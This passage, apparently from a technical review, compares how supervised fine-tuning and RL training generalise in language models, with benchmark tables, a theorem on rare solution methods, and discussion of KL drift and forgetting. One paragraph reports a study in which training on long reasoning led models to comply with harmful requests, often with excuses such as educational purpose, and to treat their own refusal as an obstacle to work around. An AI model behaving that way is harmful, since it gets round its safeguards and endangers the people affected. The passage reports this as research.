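| SFT, one solution each, RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, one solution each, 70% RL-trained and 30% stronger | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, as many solutions as RL, stronger model | 36.7 | – |
| SFT, as many solutions as RL, RL-trained model | 43.7 | – |
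| SFT, as many solutions as RL, 90% RL-trained and 10% stronger | 44.4 | – |

SFT closed the gap with RL when trained on equal numbers of solutions, including about 99,000 wrong ones. The best mixture led by 0.6 points, which is about one standard error, and that error doesn't account for variation between training runs, so it is safer to call the result a tie than a win for SFT. On the newer Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

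Even the original gap was partly due to two related benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and its variant. Without them, RL's lead over the 70–30 mixture shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2 (last column, calculated from the individual scores). MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should give about 10%, but the model that learned from the stronger model's solutions scored 1.1%, which suggests that it wasn't answering in the expected format.

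The result shows that the SFT loss isn't what prevents transfer. But as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the most useful demonstrations came from a model that had already gone through RL, so a developer would have to run RL first to get them.

RL's advantage may come partly from which problems it learns from. GRPO compares the solutions to each problem with one another, so a problem has no effect on the policy if they all succeed or all fail. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes RL's lead in vision-language models to data, and Hou and colleagues summarise its explanation as RL implicitly filtering for problems of medium difficulty. Their own results partly fit this. Dropping the problems that RL never solved cut the SFT data from about 15,000 examples to 10,000 and improved scores outside mathematics.

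#### What the theorem adds

Of the three replies to Chu and colleagues, only the one by Hou and colleagues includes a theorem, which is the result on rare solution methods described earlier. In their model, each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each solution method. Every training prompt contains a mixture of hints, while each test prompt contains a hint for only one method. After one large training step, RL's error on the test prompts is of order $1/K^3$. SFT does equally well on methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of its data, but succeeds at most half the time on methods that make up less than $1/K$.

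Hou and colleagues counted 138 methods in real solutions. With $K=138$, the theorem guarantees success for methods used in at least 20% of the demonstrations, and at most four methods can meet that condition. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in which each method's share is fixed. Collecting more solutions would add examples of a rare method but wouldn't raise its share, so the theorem doesn't explain why more data helped.

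A separate experiment supports the idea behind the theorem. When Hou and colleagues removed solutions that used the rarest methods, the trained model used those methods successfully 40 times on MMLU-Pro instead of 108. The theorem also predicts that RL will learn all the correct answers equally, but Kirk and colleagues saw variety collapse. That prediction assumes exact rewards and a starting point that treats all the methods alike, and RLHF has neither.

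### Drift and forgetting

Another explanation is that RL changes the model less than SFT does. According to Lin and colleagues, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT makes a model forget more of its old abilities than RL does, and that this forgetting goes with a larger shift in the model's output distribution. The paper attributes the smaller shift under RL to learning from the model's own samples. Lin and colleagues also describe experiments by Huan and others in which models trained on mathematics with RL stayed closer to the base model in KL divergence than SFT models did, and transferred better to other tasks.

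Training on a model's own correct samples can move it much less far from the base model than training on another author's. Suppose the base model solves a problem 25% of the time. Of all the policies that always solve it, the closest to the base model gives the base model's correct solutions in their original proportions, and its KL divergence from the base model is $\log4\approx1.4$ nats. Now suppose another author's solutions are also always correct, but the base model's log-probability for each token is on average 0.3 nats lower than the author's. A policy that imitates the author over 100 tokens has a KL divergence of 30 nats from the base model.

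This doesn't depend on the choice of loss. SFT on the base model's own correct solutions also has the policy at 1.4 nats as its target, while RL may reach any policy that is always correct. It would explain why solutions from the RL-trained model made better demonstrations than those from a stronger model. The KL penalty can't be the reason, because neither Hou and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues used one in their RL runs.

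Lin and colleagues tested the drift explanation by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model, using a KL penalty or a penalty on weight changes. Both penalties improved on plain SFT with bare answers, so drift probably causes some of the harm. But they helped less with renamed instructions than varied prompts did, and they could slightly reduce performance on the original task and on harder puzzles. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps its ability to follow instructions but may learn less.

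Forgetting also depends on what the data contain. Ren and colleagues found that training on long worked reasoning made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning had a far smaller effect. After training on the long reasoning, 67% of responses to such requests contained excuses for complying, such as an educational purpose, compared with 31% after training on the short version and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat its own refusal as an obstacle to work around.

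It is less clear whether RL can undo forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite work by Jin and others in which RL restored abilities lost during SFT, but Chu and colleagues couldn't use RL to restore lost abilities after too much SFT. Both results could be right if recovery depends on how much of the old ability is left.

### Which predictions have these experiments tested?

| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
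|---|---|---|
| SFT has no guarantee on prompts unlike its training prompts | Chu and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Agrees: accuracy often collapses, but better data can prevent this |
| Optimising a learned reward helps on new prompts if the reward is still accurate there | Kirk and colleagues | Agrees, for summaries |
| A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference | Kirk and colleagues | Disagrees, judging by diversity |
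| More demonstrations improve SFT | Hou and colleagues; Ren and colleagues | Agrees if training is long enough, though on tasks outside the bound |
| SFT fails on methods that are rare in its data | Hou and colleagues | Partly agrees: the model uses those methods less |

These experiments don't test most of the quantitative predictions. None varied the number of human comparisons to see whether the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ or $1/n$, or measured how well the comparisons covered the trained policy's responses. Kirk and colleagues checked their reward model on existing pairs of summaries, which doesn't reveal its errors on the responses that PPO learned to write. Li and colleagues present their bound as theoretical evidence for the generalisation observed after RLHF, but the bound relies on feature coverage, and these experiments deliberately changed the task.

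The earlier comparison of guarantees also predicted that RLHF should help most when the demonstrators are fallible and least when they are experts. Testing this would require training models with SFT and RLHF on demonstrations of varying quality, with the same amount of human effort for each method. Kirk and colleagues, the only ones here to use human comparisons, kept the demonstrations fixed and gave RLHF the comparisons in addition.
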